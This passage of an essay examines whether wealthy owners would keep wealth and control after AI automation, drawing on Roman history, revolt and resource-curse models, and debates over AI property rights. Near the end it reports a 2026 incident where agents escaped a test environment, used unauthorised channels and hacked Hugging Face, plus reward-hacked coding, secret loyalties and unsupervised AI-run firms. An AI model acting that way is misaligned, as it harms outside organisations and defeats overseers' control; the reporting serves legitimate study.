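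The western Roman Empire is one precedent. Rich senators bought land from small farmers or got them into debt, and by the fourth century the law tied many tenant farmers to the estates they worked. But the senators had long since stopped commanding the armies that protected those estates. The generals came to dominate the emperors, and in the fifth century the empire broke up into kingdoms whose rulers owed their position to their soldiers. By the eighth century, the old senatorial class no longer ruled anywhere in the west, although the peasants' dependence on landlords outlasted it.

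A struggle over AI could hurt the rich sooner. A group that had gained control of the most advanced systems would want to shut down its rivals, and doing so would make the shares of those rivals' investors worthless. It might also see anyone with a large fortune as a possible threat. When the general Sulla took Rome in 82 BC, he published lists of enemies whom anyone could kill and whose property the state would take. Plutarch writes of one man who had kept out of politics, found his name on a list and said he was there because of his country estate.

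The Roman comparison is limited because the senators' decline took centuries and involved foreign invasions, and because many of their descendants in Gaul stayed rich as landowners and bishops. It shows that an elite can subdue the people below it and still lose power to its own defenders, but it does not show how likely this is.

The best argument that owners would keep their property is that the people who defend it usually have property of their own. A general with a house, a pension and shares in AI companies doesn't want to set the precedent that whoever has the most drones can take what he likes, because someone else may have the most next year. If he seizes one banker's fortune, every other owner has a reason to support his rivals. Owners can therefore offer officials a share of the profits in exchange for protection.

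The economist Douglass North later made such bargains central to his account of how societies stay peaceful. As Hough and Grier summarise it in *England: Dominant Coalition in Transition*, an elite coalition that includes the military keeps order by excluding everyone else from politics and dividing the profits of its monopolies. They use this idea to explain causes of the 1688 revolution that North and Weingast had ignored, and emphasise an alliance between merchants and the navy. If they are right, English property was secure partly because its owners had armed allies as well as a parliament.

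This reply is convincing as long as the members of the coalition need one another. English merchants' trade paid for the warships that protected it. If AI ran the factories, chose the investments and operated the weapons, a financier might have nothing to offer the people who controlled the AI except a claim that they could cancel. He would be safer if several people or institutions shared that control and none could defeat the others, because each would have reason to want supporters and agreed rules. Owning property in several countries would also help protect him, although he couldn't move a data centre from one country to another.

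## Whether the public could still resist

Ordinary people can put pressure on the rich by stopping work, depriving the government of taxes, refusing to buy things, voting or revolting. These methods helped to win pensions, public schools and shorter working days from employers and governments that had resisted. Most of these methods would be much weaker if people's work were worth little.

### What people can withhold

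American car workers went on strike against three carmakers for about six weeks in 2023. Ford put its lost profit at $1.7 billion, and the workers won raises of 25% over four and a half years. If robots had built the cars, production would have continued and Ford would have had little reason to negotiate. A few people, such as the engineers who repair a city's power lines, might keep the power to disrupt production or services by striking for a while, but they could use it to raise their own pay without helping anyone else. Trammell and Ho imagine a substitute for the strike, in which each citizen owns some machinery and a switch that turns it off.

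Carvalho (2025) points out in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that AI companies could also go on strike by refusing to serve a country or company they disliked. Ukraine's dependence on Starlink gave Musk a similar power. Carvalho calls his overall scenario a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but very bad outcome, and accepts that the threat would be weaker if good AI were cheap enough for anyone to run.

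A government that relies on taxes on wages has a financial reason to look after workers, because it loses money when they are ill, badly educated or eager to emigrate. It has this reason even though people rarely threaten its income by refusing to pay, since employers deduct most of the tax from their wages. Taxes on personal income and payrolls provide more than four-fifths of US federal revenue. If wages disappeared, most of that money would too, and the government would lose its financial reason to keep people healthy and skilled.

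An unemployed person's vote still counts as much as anyone else's. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal responsibility for AI agents, predicts on this basis that people will keep the power to elect representatives and regulate AI. Unemployed people would also have more time for politics. But voters depend on officials to carry out their choices, and voters who have lost their jobs don't always choose redistribution.

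Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, reviews research showing that workers whose jobs are at risk from automation often turn to right-wing populist parties, many of which don't favour larger welfare payments. This happens even in countries that already compensate people who fall behind. He suggests that these workers care about more than the wage. In his survey of 8,234 adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, a fifth of workers said they would keep their job even if offered 120% of their salary to leave. When people expected AI to damage jobs in their industry, those who valued work for its purpose, companionship or status showed the sharpest rise in the belief that politics is "rigged".

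The survey measures what people expect and doesn't show how they vote after losing a job. Google DeepMind, where Jacobs also works, supported it. Still, it gives reason to doubt that mass unemployment would automatically produce a majority for taxing the owners of AI. If voters were angry mainly at immigrants or at one another, a financial elite could survive for a long time in a democracy.

### Why elites grant the vote

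*A Theory of Political Transitions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2001) explains why a rich elite would give votes to people who are likely to tax it. The poor can threaten a revolution, especially in a recession, when they have few wages to lose by revolting. The elite could promise them money, but it could break that promise once the economy recovered and the threat had passed. Votes are harder to take back, so granting them makes the promise believable. The elite uses repression instead if it costs less than redistribution.

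Acemoglu and Robinson argue in a related paper that a small concession can make matters worse, because protesters may take it as a sign of weakness and demand more. The elite may then have to choose between repression and full democracy.

In a simple version of the model, G is the yearly income that the public could take from the owners, p is the chance that a revolt succeeds, and c is what the revolt would cost the public, as a yearly average. A revolt is worthwhile if pG is greater than c. Owners who want to prevent one must therefore hand over at least

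pG − c

a year. They will do so only if this is less than R, the yearly cost of repression. The table applies the rule to invented numbers.

| Situation | G | p | c | Smallest concession | R | Owners' cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People do the work and the policing | 40 | 50% | 10 | 10 | 20 | Concede |
| Machines do the work, people do the policing | 400 | 50% | 5 | 195 | 250 | Concede |
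| Machines do both | 400 | 5% | 5 | 15 | 8 | Repress |
| Machines do both and watch everyone | 400 | 1% | 5 | 0 | 8 | Do nothing |

If only production were automated, the public would become more dangerous to the owners. The owners would have ten times as much to lose, and people without wages would risk less by rebelling. Repression would no longer stop the factories, but it would still be expensive because the soldiers would know how badly the owners needed them. If machines also replaced the soldiers and police, a revolt would have little chance of success and repression would cost very little. In the last row, people would lose more by revolting than they could expect to gain, so the owners would not have to offer them anything.

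The second row also suggests that owners might pay people without giving them any power. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the elite has to give people the vote to make its promises believable, because the threat of revolt fades when a recession ends. If unemployment were permanent, the threat could be too, and the owners would have to keep paying for as long as it lasted. Bismarck's government in Germany introduced health, accident and old-age insurance in the 1880s while banning the socialist party, which *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) describes as outbidding the party. But people who accepted payments instead of votes would have no protection if machines later made repression easy.

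Most rich countries are already democracies, so the owners would have to take votes away or make them meaningless. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that redistribution gives elites a motive for a coup, and that very unequal societies are less likely to remain democratic. With the table's numbers, a 50% tax imposed by the majority would cost the owners 200 a year, while automated repression would cost them 8.

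The history of Britain's Reform Act of 1832 partly supports the model. In 1830 farm labourers in southern England smashed the threshing machines that were taking their winter work. The courts hanged 19 rioters and sent about 500 to Australia, but areas near the riots elected more supporters of reform the following year. Aidt, Leon and colleagues, in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, find that believable threats of revolution led to similar reforms elsewhere in Europe and in Africa. But the labourers gained little from the Act because it gave the vote mainly to middle-class men.

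In *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel (2026) reviews the research and doubts that fear of revolt was the main cause of democracy, noting that countries with many privately owned guns are no more likely to be democratic. That is weak evidence against Acemoglu and Robinson, since a crowd can threaten a government with strikes and riots without owning many guns. He gives more weight to rulers' need for mass armies and educated workers, and points out that most European countries introduced universal suffrage around the time of major wars. Automation would reduce those needs too, so the public's position would get worse whichever explanation is right. The main exception he discusses is that rebels might obtain cheap autonomous drones, which would raise both p and R.

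### AI revenue and oil revenue

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) compare a government funded by AI with one funded by oil. They argue that governments and companies look after people because people bring in money or can threaten their power. A government funded by oil has less reason to build schools, and people without money find it harder to make demands. AI could be worse than oil, because oil runs out and needs workers to pump it.

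The Intelligence Curse proposes watching the sources of government revenue for a warning sign. In 2022, corporate taxes provided 11.5% of revenue in the average country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Oil provides about 30% of revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If AI companies began to supply shares as large as oil does in those countries, Drago and Laine would conclude that the curse was taking hold. They also expect competition to discourage countries from taxing AI companies to support their people, since a country that did so might fall behind one that didn't.

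The best-known evidence for such a curse comes from *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001), which compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Oil exporters tended to be more authoritarian, both inside and outside the Middle East. Ross found some support for three explanations. Oil revenue let governments keep taxes low and buy off opponents, it let them spend more on security forces, and growth based on oil did less to create the educated workforce that demanded a say in government elsewhere.

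Comparing countries can mislead, though, because an oil exporter may have been undemocratic before it exported any oil. Saudi Arabia, for example, was already an absolute monarchy. Haber and Menaldo therefore followed each country over time in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2008). They found that countries did not generally become less democratic as they came to depend more on oil or minerals. The version published in 2011 used data from 1800 to 2006 and reached the same conclusion.

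In their reply, Andersen and Ross argue that this long period hides a change in the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries. After governments took control of the industry, authoritarian countries with more oil became less likely to turn into democracies. This is persuasive, because a government can't fund itself with money it doesn't receive. In his 2013 review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, Ross considered the evidence robust that oil makes authoritarian regimes last longer.

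Oil doesn't necessarily destroy democracies. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites the political scientist Thad Dunning, who found that Latin America's oil-rich countries were on average more democratic than their neighbours. He argues that oil money can reassure the rich because a government can use it to help the poor without taxing anyone else. AI would reassure the rich less, since its owners would be among the richest people in the country.

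Ross's evidence about oil-funded governments would not apply if private companies kept the income from AI and avoided tax, because the government would be short of money. The comparison with oil fits better if the government taxes AI heavily or owns it. The revenue could then support everyone, but it could also free the government from needing anyone's work. Whether people benefited would depend on how much control they had over the government when the money arrived.

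When companies found oil in Norway in 1969, the country had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials and a free press. Its sovereign wealth fund now holds more than $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine accept that good institutions let Norway escape the resource curse, and they cite research finding that new oil discoveries did little harm in countries that were already quite democratic. But most Norwegians of working age have jobs, and most of the state's revenue doesn't come from oil. Norway's experience therefore shows that a democracy can manage a windfall, but not whether democracy would survive if nobody needed the voters' work.

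Qatar is a closer comparison. Foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of its population and do most of the work, but they get much less than citizens do, even though the country couldn't function without them. Citizens receive free healthcare, free schooling and often a government job, but they can't vote out their ruler. So people can live well without being useful to the economy. Von Knebel thinks autocracies that provided for their citizens this way might be the most stable kind, because they would be popular.

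Not every oil-rich ruler is so generous. Oman and Equatorial Guinea earned similar amounts per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat ruled each country from the 1970s onwards. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Equatorial Guinea's infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010. Drago and Laine cite the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who attribute the generosity of Oman and most other Gulf monarchies to the threat of revolt. Their explanation supports Acemoglu and Robinson's model, and it means a ruler with automated police could have less reason to be generous.

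### People whom rich countries already support

Trammell and Ho think such forecasts may be too fatalistic. Nearly every developed country already supports large numbers of people whose work earns little, including the elderly, the disabled and the destitute. The rich also make one another pay for this, because their taxes fund the courts that pursue any of them who cheat on their taxes. Trammell and Ho see no law of nature preventing this from continuing forever, though they admit that a shock could upset it.

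Many of these people have more leverage than their earnings suggest. About three-quarters of Americans over 65 voted in 2024, compared with less than half of those under 25. Pensioners also have working children, who would have to support them if the government didn't, and most workers expect to grow old. A politician who cut pensions would therefore anger workers as well as pensioners.

Foreign aid roughly shows what people receive when they have neither votes nor relatives in the donor country. Rich countries gave about 0.3% of their national income in aid in 2024, while OECD governments spent about 21% of GDP on pensions, healthcare and other social support. The comparison exaggerates the effect of votes, because workers helped pay for their own pensions and people abroad have their own governments. But the gap is so large that goodwill alone probably wouldn't support a whole population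 well.

After full automation, few people would have a working relative, but the public could still vote unless someone took that right away. People without jobs would also be an overwhelming majority, unlike pensioners and disabled people today. Growth would make them cheaper to support. If output grew tenfold, a programme that costs 20% of output today would cost only 2% at the same standard of living. Even selfish owners might rather pay 2% than live among desperate people. The public could then be comfortable, as Qatar's citizens are, while its share of the world's wealth shrank and the owners decided how much it received.

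### Whether the rich need customers

Henry Ford's 1914 pay rise is weak evidence for the common belief that the rich would have to share their income because otherwise nobody could buy what their companies make. People often cite it because Ford roughly doubled his workers' pay to $5 a day, supposedly so that they could afford his cars. But he had about 14,000 workers and made more than 200,000 cars a year, so his workers could only ever be a small part of his market. He had a better reason to raise pay, which was that so many workers were quitting that he had hired more than 50,000 people in 1913 to keep those 14,000 jobs filled.

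Owners as a group don't profit by giving people the money to buy their products. Suppose they pay $100 in tax, the government gives it to the public, and the public spends it on the owners' goods, which cost $60 to make. The owners have their $100 back, but they have used up $60 worth of energy, materials and machine time that they could have used for themselves.

Saint-Paul (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy*, uses a model to show that some owners could still gain from a basic income. In the model, AI has replaced all skilled workers, everyone else earns the same low wage, and people buy the most necessary products first. Suppose each person earns $10, and every product sells for $1 and costs its owner 50 cents to make. Without a basic income, people buy only the ten most necessary products, so the owner of the twelfth sells nothing.

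If the government taxed profits at one-third and shared out the proceeds, each person would receive another $2 and buy twelve products. The owner of the twelfth would earn 33 cents per customer after tax instead of nothing. But the owners of the first ten would each earn 33 cents per customer instead of 50, and total after-tax profits would fall from $5 per customer to $4. Makers of luxuries would therefore want a basic income, and makers of necessities would oppose it. Saint-Paul finds that the makers of necessities could block redistribution entirely if owners competed to reward politicians. A family with a stake in every company would probably side with them, because it would care about total profits.

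Companies also don't have to sell to households. A mine can sell ore to a steelworks, the steelworks can sell steel to a robot factory, and the factory can sell robots to the mine. Drago and Laine expect more of the economy to run in such loops. Somebody still has to want what the loops produce, but that could be an owner who wants a settlement on Mars or protection from rivals, or a government that wants weapons. Such demand could replace mass consumption once machines could make everything the owners wanted, including more machines, and the owners wanted enough to keep the machines busy.

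The economy is a long way from that point. Households buy about two-thirds of US output, and many large fortunes depend on companies that sell to them. A sudden loss of wages would hurt shops, carmakers, the advertisers that provide most of Meta's revenue, and the banks that lend to these businesses. Many owners therefore have an interest in keeping people's incomes up during the transition. Owners of land, energy and chips have less reason to do so, because they could sell to AI companies instead.

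### Educated people without careers

Peter Turchin, who uses historical data to study political upheaval, compares workers with horses. The number of horses in the United States fell from 21 million in 1900 to 3 million in 1960 as engines replaced them. Unlike horses, people can rebel, but Turchin argues that poor people rarely make a revolution on their own. They need leaders and organisation, which usually come from "counter-elites", people who have broken with the ruling elite. Many of these are educated and ambitious, and expected to join the elite but couldn't.

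AI could create many frustrated would-be elites, because it threatens the jobs of people with advanced degrees. Turchin worries most about lawyers. The United States had 1.5 lawyers per thousand people in 1970 and 4 by 2010, and their starting salaries have split into two groups, one around $190,000 and a larger one around $60,000. He cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could automate 44% of legal work, and notes that the revolutionaries Robespierre, Lenin and Castro were all lawyers.

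Those three names are weak evidence, since lawyers are also common among politicians who never start a revolution. Turchin agrees that the number of Americans at the most rebellious age is falling, though he doesn't consider their number the most important cause of unrest. His more general point is plausible. A hundred thousand unemployed graduates who can write, raise money and argue in court are harder to ignore than the same number without those skills. AI might make those skills more widely available, but to governments as well as rebels.

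Even if frustrated professionals overthrew the financial elite, they wouldn't necessarily give power to the public. In Russia, Lenin's government nationalised the banks and took the landowners' estates, but his party then ruled without free elections for about seventy years.

Turchin expects generative AI to destabilise societies within about a decade. People will probably still do most of the policing and fighting then, as in the second row of the table, so owners would have more reason to make concessions than they might later. The first professionals to lose their careers would also have savings, contacts and experience of running organisations, all of which their children might lack if work never returned.

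## Whether owners could direct the AI systems they own

A financier whose property is safe from the government and the public still has to get the AI systems that run it to do what he wants. Owners already have a milder version of this problem with human managers.

### Owners who know less than their managers

Economists call it the principal-agent problem. The manager (the agent) knows more about the company than the owner (the principal) does, and wants somewhat different things. A chief executive who owns 1% of a company and spends $20 million of its money on a jet bears only $200,000 of the cost. An investor with 0.1% of the shares who paid lawyers $50,000 to stop him would save herself only $20,000. In general, a shareholder with a fraction s of the company gains by investigating if

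s × p × W > c

where W is the amount the manager would waste, p is the chance of stopping him and c is the cost of trying. A family with 30% of the shares therefore has much more reason to watch the managers than a saver with an index fund does.

Millidge argues that AI would make this problem worse. He thinks shareholders can already do little more than prevent the worst abuses by managers. AI systems that ran a company would work faster than its shareholders, have more information and probably be more capable. They could coordinate with AI systems at other companies, and would often work in new industries that investors hardly understood. He concludes that people might lose practical control long before dilution reduced their share of the world's wealth below half.

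The speed of AI systems would by itself make it hard for owners to direct them. If a system makes 10,000 decisions a day and an auditor needs ten minutes to check one, she can check 48 in an eight-hour day. If one decision in a thousand harms the owners, she will find a harmful one about every three weeks, and in that time she will miss about 200 others.

But owners would also have ways to control AI systems that they lack with human managers. A company could test an AI system in a thousand staged situations that tempt it to misbehave before putting it to work. It could also read the system's private conversations and use other AI systems to check the records. *How to Count AIs* proposes a public register of what each system is authorised to do, so that a supplier's computer would reject a $20,000 order from a system authorised to spend only $10,000.

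These tools might make ordinary theft rarer. They would help less with decisions a system is authorized to make, such as which of two factories to build, because the owner would have to understand the system's reasons to judge them. The owner could ask a second AI system to judge the first, but would then have to trust the second.

Delaware, where most large American companies register, requires company directors to be human beings. A director who approved everything an AI system recommended would still satisfy that rule.

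### Why owners might give up control

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe in *Gradual Disempowerment* how owners could lose influence without any AI system rebelling. They expect AI to become better and faster than people at choosing investments and suppliers. A company that made its AI systems wait for human approval would then lose business to one that didn't. Companies would also stop training people for work they expected AI to take over, so fewer people could take the decisions back later.

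Suppose two companies start at the same size. One supervises its AI systems closely and grows by 8% a year, while the other lets its systems make the decisions and grows by 12%. The second company would be about twice as large as the first after twenty years, and about six times as large after fifty. Investors would widen the gap by moving their money to the faster company. AI systems could end up running most of the economy with little supervision, even if every owner would have preferred more.

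In the milder outcome Kulveit and colleagues describe, people stay wealthy, but AI systems make most economic decisions and most production serves other AI operations. In the harsher one, AI-run companies outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. Both could happen even if each system followed its owner's instructions. For example, every owner might tell an AI system to grow their company, and every system might then buy land and lobby for cheap electricity. Together, the owners would have made housing and heating unaffordable, although none had asked for that.

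One reply is that owners who dislike the results can replace the system, take the profits as dividends or close the company. Kulveit and colleagues answer that competitors who keep delegating will displace those who resist. In the example, an owner who insisted on supervision would have half as much after twenty years as one who didn't. His fortune would still have more than quadrupled, so a family that cared enough about control could afford the supervision, though it would control a shrinking share of the economy.

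Companies that lost money to cheating or unreliable AI managers would also earn less than their competitors, so owners would pay for supervision wherever it prevented large enough losses. Competition would protect profits better than it protected the owners' other wishes, such as receiving dividends, because a company that never paid a dividend would grow faster than an otherwise identical one that paid out half its profits.

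Owners could ask the government to require human approval at every company, so that none would lose business to the others. Large asset managers might support this, because they hold shares in all the competitors. However, Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to be under similar pressure, since countries compete with one another and companies that profit from AI would lobby against restrictions.

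The mechanism is plausible but has not yet been measured. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking what fraction of major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much those systems spend without supervision, which would show whether owners were giving up control. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A serious accident that made governments halt development could give owners time to change course.

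### Would superintelligent AI respect ownership?

AI systems may keep following instructions in the gradual scenario. Other writers doubt that superintelligent AI, which would be far more capable than any person, would. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that such AI would probably kill everyone, compares relying on legal ownership to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card and waving it at the sea.

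In *Dos Capital*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that their conclusion follows from their premises, but lists several premises they leave unstated. People would have to survive, own most of the capital and invest sensibly in a world where AI was smarter than they were. Everyone would also have to respect private property indefinitely, even when it consisted of galaxies.

In *On Owning Galaxies* (January 2026), Simon Lermen argues that property depends on force, and that superintelligent AI would have more force than any state. It might not need force, because it could persuade owners to sign away their property in valid contracts. If there were many such systems, they might respect one another's property, but they would have no reason to respect people's.

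Lermen also argues that even an AI that cared about humanity would have no reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that existed when it became powerful. The financial elite could therefore lose their position even if AI turned out well for almost everyone else.

Lermen's case that AI would take everything is weaker. It requires AI to have overwhelming power and goals that conflict with people's. (Having a "goal" here means only that a system acts in ways that tend to bring about some result, whether or not it feels anything.) To make the conflict seem likely, Lermen asks readers what they would do in the AI's place if they could either keep the universe or hand it to a less intelligent species. Their answers are poor evidence, because people's appetite for power comes from evolution, while an AI system's behaviour comes from its training. Conflicting goals are still a serious risk,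 because developers cannot verify that training has produced the goals they intended.

### Whose instructions would prevail

Replying to Lermen in the comments on the post, Scott Alexander agrees that nobody would keep anything if AI were misaligned. But he thinks it is quite possible that AI will follow its specification, the developer's document on how its models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. He expects future versions to tell AI systems to serve users well, obey national law and defer to some kind of corporate board, which the government would eventually join. Money could then keep its value, partly because the people in charge would be rich and would want to preserve the existing order.

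Critics in the same discussion reply that today's models don't follow their specifications reliably, since they sometimes cheat at programming tasks. Another participant answers that models mostly do follow them, and cheat at programming because training rewards cheating. That would make the problem easier to fix if developers noticed what they were rewarding.

The critics also note that the Model Spec tells models not to act as enforcers of the law. A system that obeyed this rule might not stop somebody else from stealing a family's shares, even though it would refuse to steal them itself.

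Shareholders would not directly control even a perfectly obedient AI system. A family might own 30% of a shipping company that rents its AI system from a developer. The family votes for directors, the directors choose executives, and the executives instruct the system. The developer can overrule the executives because it decides what the system will refuse to do, and the state can overrule the developer by changing the law. The system could refuse to help the family hide profits from the tax authorities. If the government secretly ordered the developer to hand over the company's records, the family might never find out.

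Buying shares in the developer would help financial families direct its AI systems only if the shares carried enough votes, and outside investors in the leading developers mostly lack enough votes. These families would therefore have less direct control than executives, developers or officials, unless they also held one of those positions.

Alexander refers to *AI 2027*, a scenario he helped write. In one of its endings, a committee of technology executives and government officials approves all changes to the specification. People with the right AI investments become billionaires or trillionaires, but even the richest rank below the few people who control the AI systems. One reader objected that the committee had replaced shareholders as the ruling class. Alexander replied that some of its members might be large shareholders, and that a group drawn from the existing elite would probably keep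 money around. He may well be right that the rich would keep their fortunes, but most of them would still have no say over AI in this scenario.

### Hidden loyalties

Secret loyalties in AI systems could help someone stage a coup, and they would also threaten shareholders. If an insider secretly made a developer's AI loyal to himself, he could overrule all the shareholders on how it was used, without their knowing.

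Alexander thinks a chief executive would find this very hard, because it would take highly skilled accomplices to change every important model over several months without anyone reporting them. He notes that people who worked on alignment at OpenAI have repeatedly quit and founded competitors, which doesn't suggest blind loyalty to its chief executive. He compares the task to the head of a car company trying to put a secret remote control in every car.

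Volkswagen's history suggests that a company's owners may not know how its products behave. The company sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only while a test was running. Regulators exposed this in 2015, years after the first of these cars went on sale, and Volkswagen's shares lost about a third of their value in two days. Fewer engineers would help one man take over the world than would help a company cheat on a test, but Volkswagen's shareholders still lost money because of a secret they had no practical way to discover.

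A company could also train its AI to favour the company itself over customers and the public. This would require less secrecy among colleagues, since many of them might benefit.

### What happened at OpenAI in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models with some safeguards reduced. It says the models communicated through unauthorised channels, gained access to the internet and entered other organisations' systems. It also says these actions were misaligned with the goals of their tasks.

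Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, where they tried to work out how to get past a common hacking test. These figures come from METR, a research institute that evaluates AI models. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, so outsiders know less about what came before.

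Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know its agents were hacking Hugging Face. Staff had seen models reach the internet from a test environment in late May, and the evaluation continued after an alert in June, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI had the legal right to stop the agents and its engineers could read their records, whereas a shareholder who relied on quarterly reports could not have noticed the hacking in time.

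OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. Companies make a similar mistake when they pay salespeople for every contract they sign and later find that some are fake. OpenAI concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*.

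The incident is good evidence that a developer can lose track of a large group of cooperating agents for several days, but much weaker evidence that AI systems would reject human ownership. The agents were trying to beat a test, and nothing in these accounts suggests they were trying to acquire property or free themselves from OpenAI. The model mainly responsible was a prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. After discovering the attack, OpenAI could still investigate the agents and change its safeguards.

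METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wants companies to log such incidents and investigate how training produced the behaviour, preferably with independent researchers.

### AI systems that own property

Some scholars propose giving AI systems their own property, partly to make them less dangerous. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that people and misaligned AGI would by default be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. The table illustrates this with invented numbers, with the result for people first in each cell and the result for AI second.

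| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| People keep the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| People attack | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue for damages. In their model, if these rights led to trade that raised each side's payoff for peace from 3 to 6, neither humans nor AI systems would gain by attacking a peaceful partner, because an attack would bring only 4. But a side that expected to be attacked would still do better to attack (1 instead of 0), so the rights would work only if both sides trusted them to last.

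Guive Assadi objects that this proposal assumes AI systems would want to buy human labour, which they might not after full automation. In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi argues that letting AI systems own property would protect even people who live entirely on what they own. He compares this to the position of Alaska, whose wealth he puts at roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 American states could easily win a war against Alaska, but he argues that they don't seize its wealth because every other owner would then fear being next, and the economy would suffer. He thinks AI systems with property would have the same reason to leave human owners alone.

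The argument fails if one AI system becomes strong enough to win alone, or if many AI systems can act as one. Assadi thinks the first danger is small, and puts the chance that better software will suddenly make AI far more capable at 5–10%. He expects AI to enter the economy gradually, so that AI systems come to depend on existing property law while people are still useful.

Mowshowitz raises a harder objection, that AI systems might take people's property while respecting one another's. Rulers have often treated a wealthy but powerless group this way, and Edward I's seizure of Jewish wealth didn't stop Italian merchants from lending to him. Assadi replies that conquerors seldom take everything, and that some Indian royal houses kept their lands throughout British rule. He also thinks denying AI systems rights would encourage them to unite against people. But he accepts that British colonists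 in nineteenth-century Tasmania took everything from a people who had far less advanced technology and no authorities who could negotiate.

AI systems that owned property could gain a larger share of wealth without taking anything by force. For example, they might start with 10% of all wealth and reinvest everything, so their wealth grows by 12% a year, while people spend some of their income and theirs grows by 8%. After about sixty years, AI systems would own half of all wealth, although people's wealth would have grown a hundredfold. Mowshowitz expects AI systems to end up with all the capital, because they would be the best investors.

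The developers' shareholders could lose income much sooner. If AI systems received wages, a developer could recover the cost of training them only if the systems chose to repay it. Investors' returns would then depend on something closer to voluntary payments than a legal claim on profits. Assadi considers this arrangement an advantage, because companies would have to build AI that wanted to repay them.

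*How to Count AIs* proposes a compromise called the algorithmic corporation, in which people would own the company and have the right to its profits, but AI systems would run it. The owner could take the company's assets as dividends and close it, or let the AI systems use some of the assets for their own goals as a kind of salary. An owner would have little reason to interfere while the company was profitable.

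A rich family that wanted to keep its share of the world's wealth would have good reason to oppose these proposals to give AI systems property rights. But it might support them if it feared that AI systems would otherwise take everything.

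## What taxes and shared ownership could change

A government could tax the owners of AI and pay everyone else an income, or give everyone else part of the property. Trammell and Ho rank the main proposals by how much control each gives citizens over capital and the income from it. The table follows their order and adds who could later take each benefit away.

| Proposal | What citizens get | Who could take it away |
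|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Gifts from the owners | Any owner who stops giving |
| Universal basic income | Regular cash from the government | Whoever controls the budget |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Cash or services, paid for by shares the state owns | Whoever controls the fund |
| Universal basic capital | Shares of their own | A government that confiscates the shares, or buyers if citizens may sell |
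| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Machines they own and can turn off | Anyone who can disable the switches or frighten people out of using them |

Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on philanthropy, which would last only as long as rich people expected one another to give. A basic income is more secure, but citizens control it only through their votes, and the government could lose the revenue that funds it if companies moved abroad. A sovereign wealth fund that owns 10% of a company still receives 10% of the dividends after the company moves. Citizens who own shares directly also keep receiving dividends, and no official decides how much to pass on to them.

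But owning shares more directly doesn't always give people more influence. Trammell and Ho accept that citizens might have more control if a democratic state held shares in a fund and used its votes aggressively than if citizens held the shares individually. This is likely if most people ignore their votes, as Vanguard's investors mostly do.

Governments could also hand out cash and let people buy their own shares. Trammell and Ho say this might fail because people might save too little and small investors can't buy into many private companies. Each person's shares also help protect other people, because widespread ownership makes it harder for a few rich people to dominate everyone.

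If people can sell their shares, ownership might not stay widespread for long. In 1992 Russia's government began giving every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Inflation was destroying people's savings, and many sold their vouchers cheaply to investors who used them to take over factories. A ban on selling would prevent this, but citizens could then not sell their shares in an emergency.

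### Norway and Alaska

Norway and Alaska both turned oil money into public funds. Norway's fund is worth $2.3 trillion and helps pay for public services, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders pushes for 50% public ownership of American AI companies*. The government's guideline is to spend about 3% of the fund a year, which would now be $69 billion, or roughly $12,000 per resident. Alaska's fund, worth a little over $80 billion in 2025, pays residents in cash, usually $1,000 to $2,000 each a year.

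Alaska's constitution protects the money in the fund but not the yearly payment. In 2016, after oil revenue collapsed, Governor Bill Walker vetoed half the money for the payment, and each resident received $1,022 instead of about $2,050. The state supreme court upheld the veto the following year. Walker's successor won the 2018 election after promising much larger payments, but the legislature refused to fund them. The fund has been durable, and Alaskans still receive a payment every year, but elected officials decide how much of its income people get.

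Norway's fund is not allowed to hold more than 10% of the votes in any company, and it usually holds far less. In November 2025 it voted its roughly 1% stake in Tesla against a pay package for Elon Musk that could be worth $1 trillion, but more than 75% of the votes cast supported the package. A fund like Norway's can therefore give the public a large income from companies without giving it much say in what they do.

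### A public half of the AI companies

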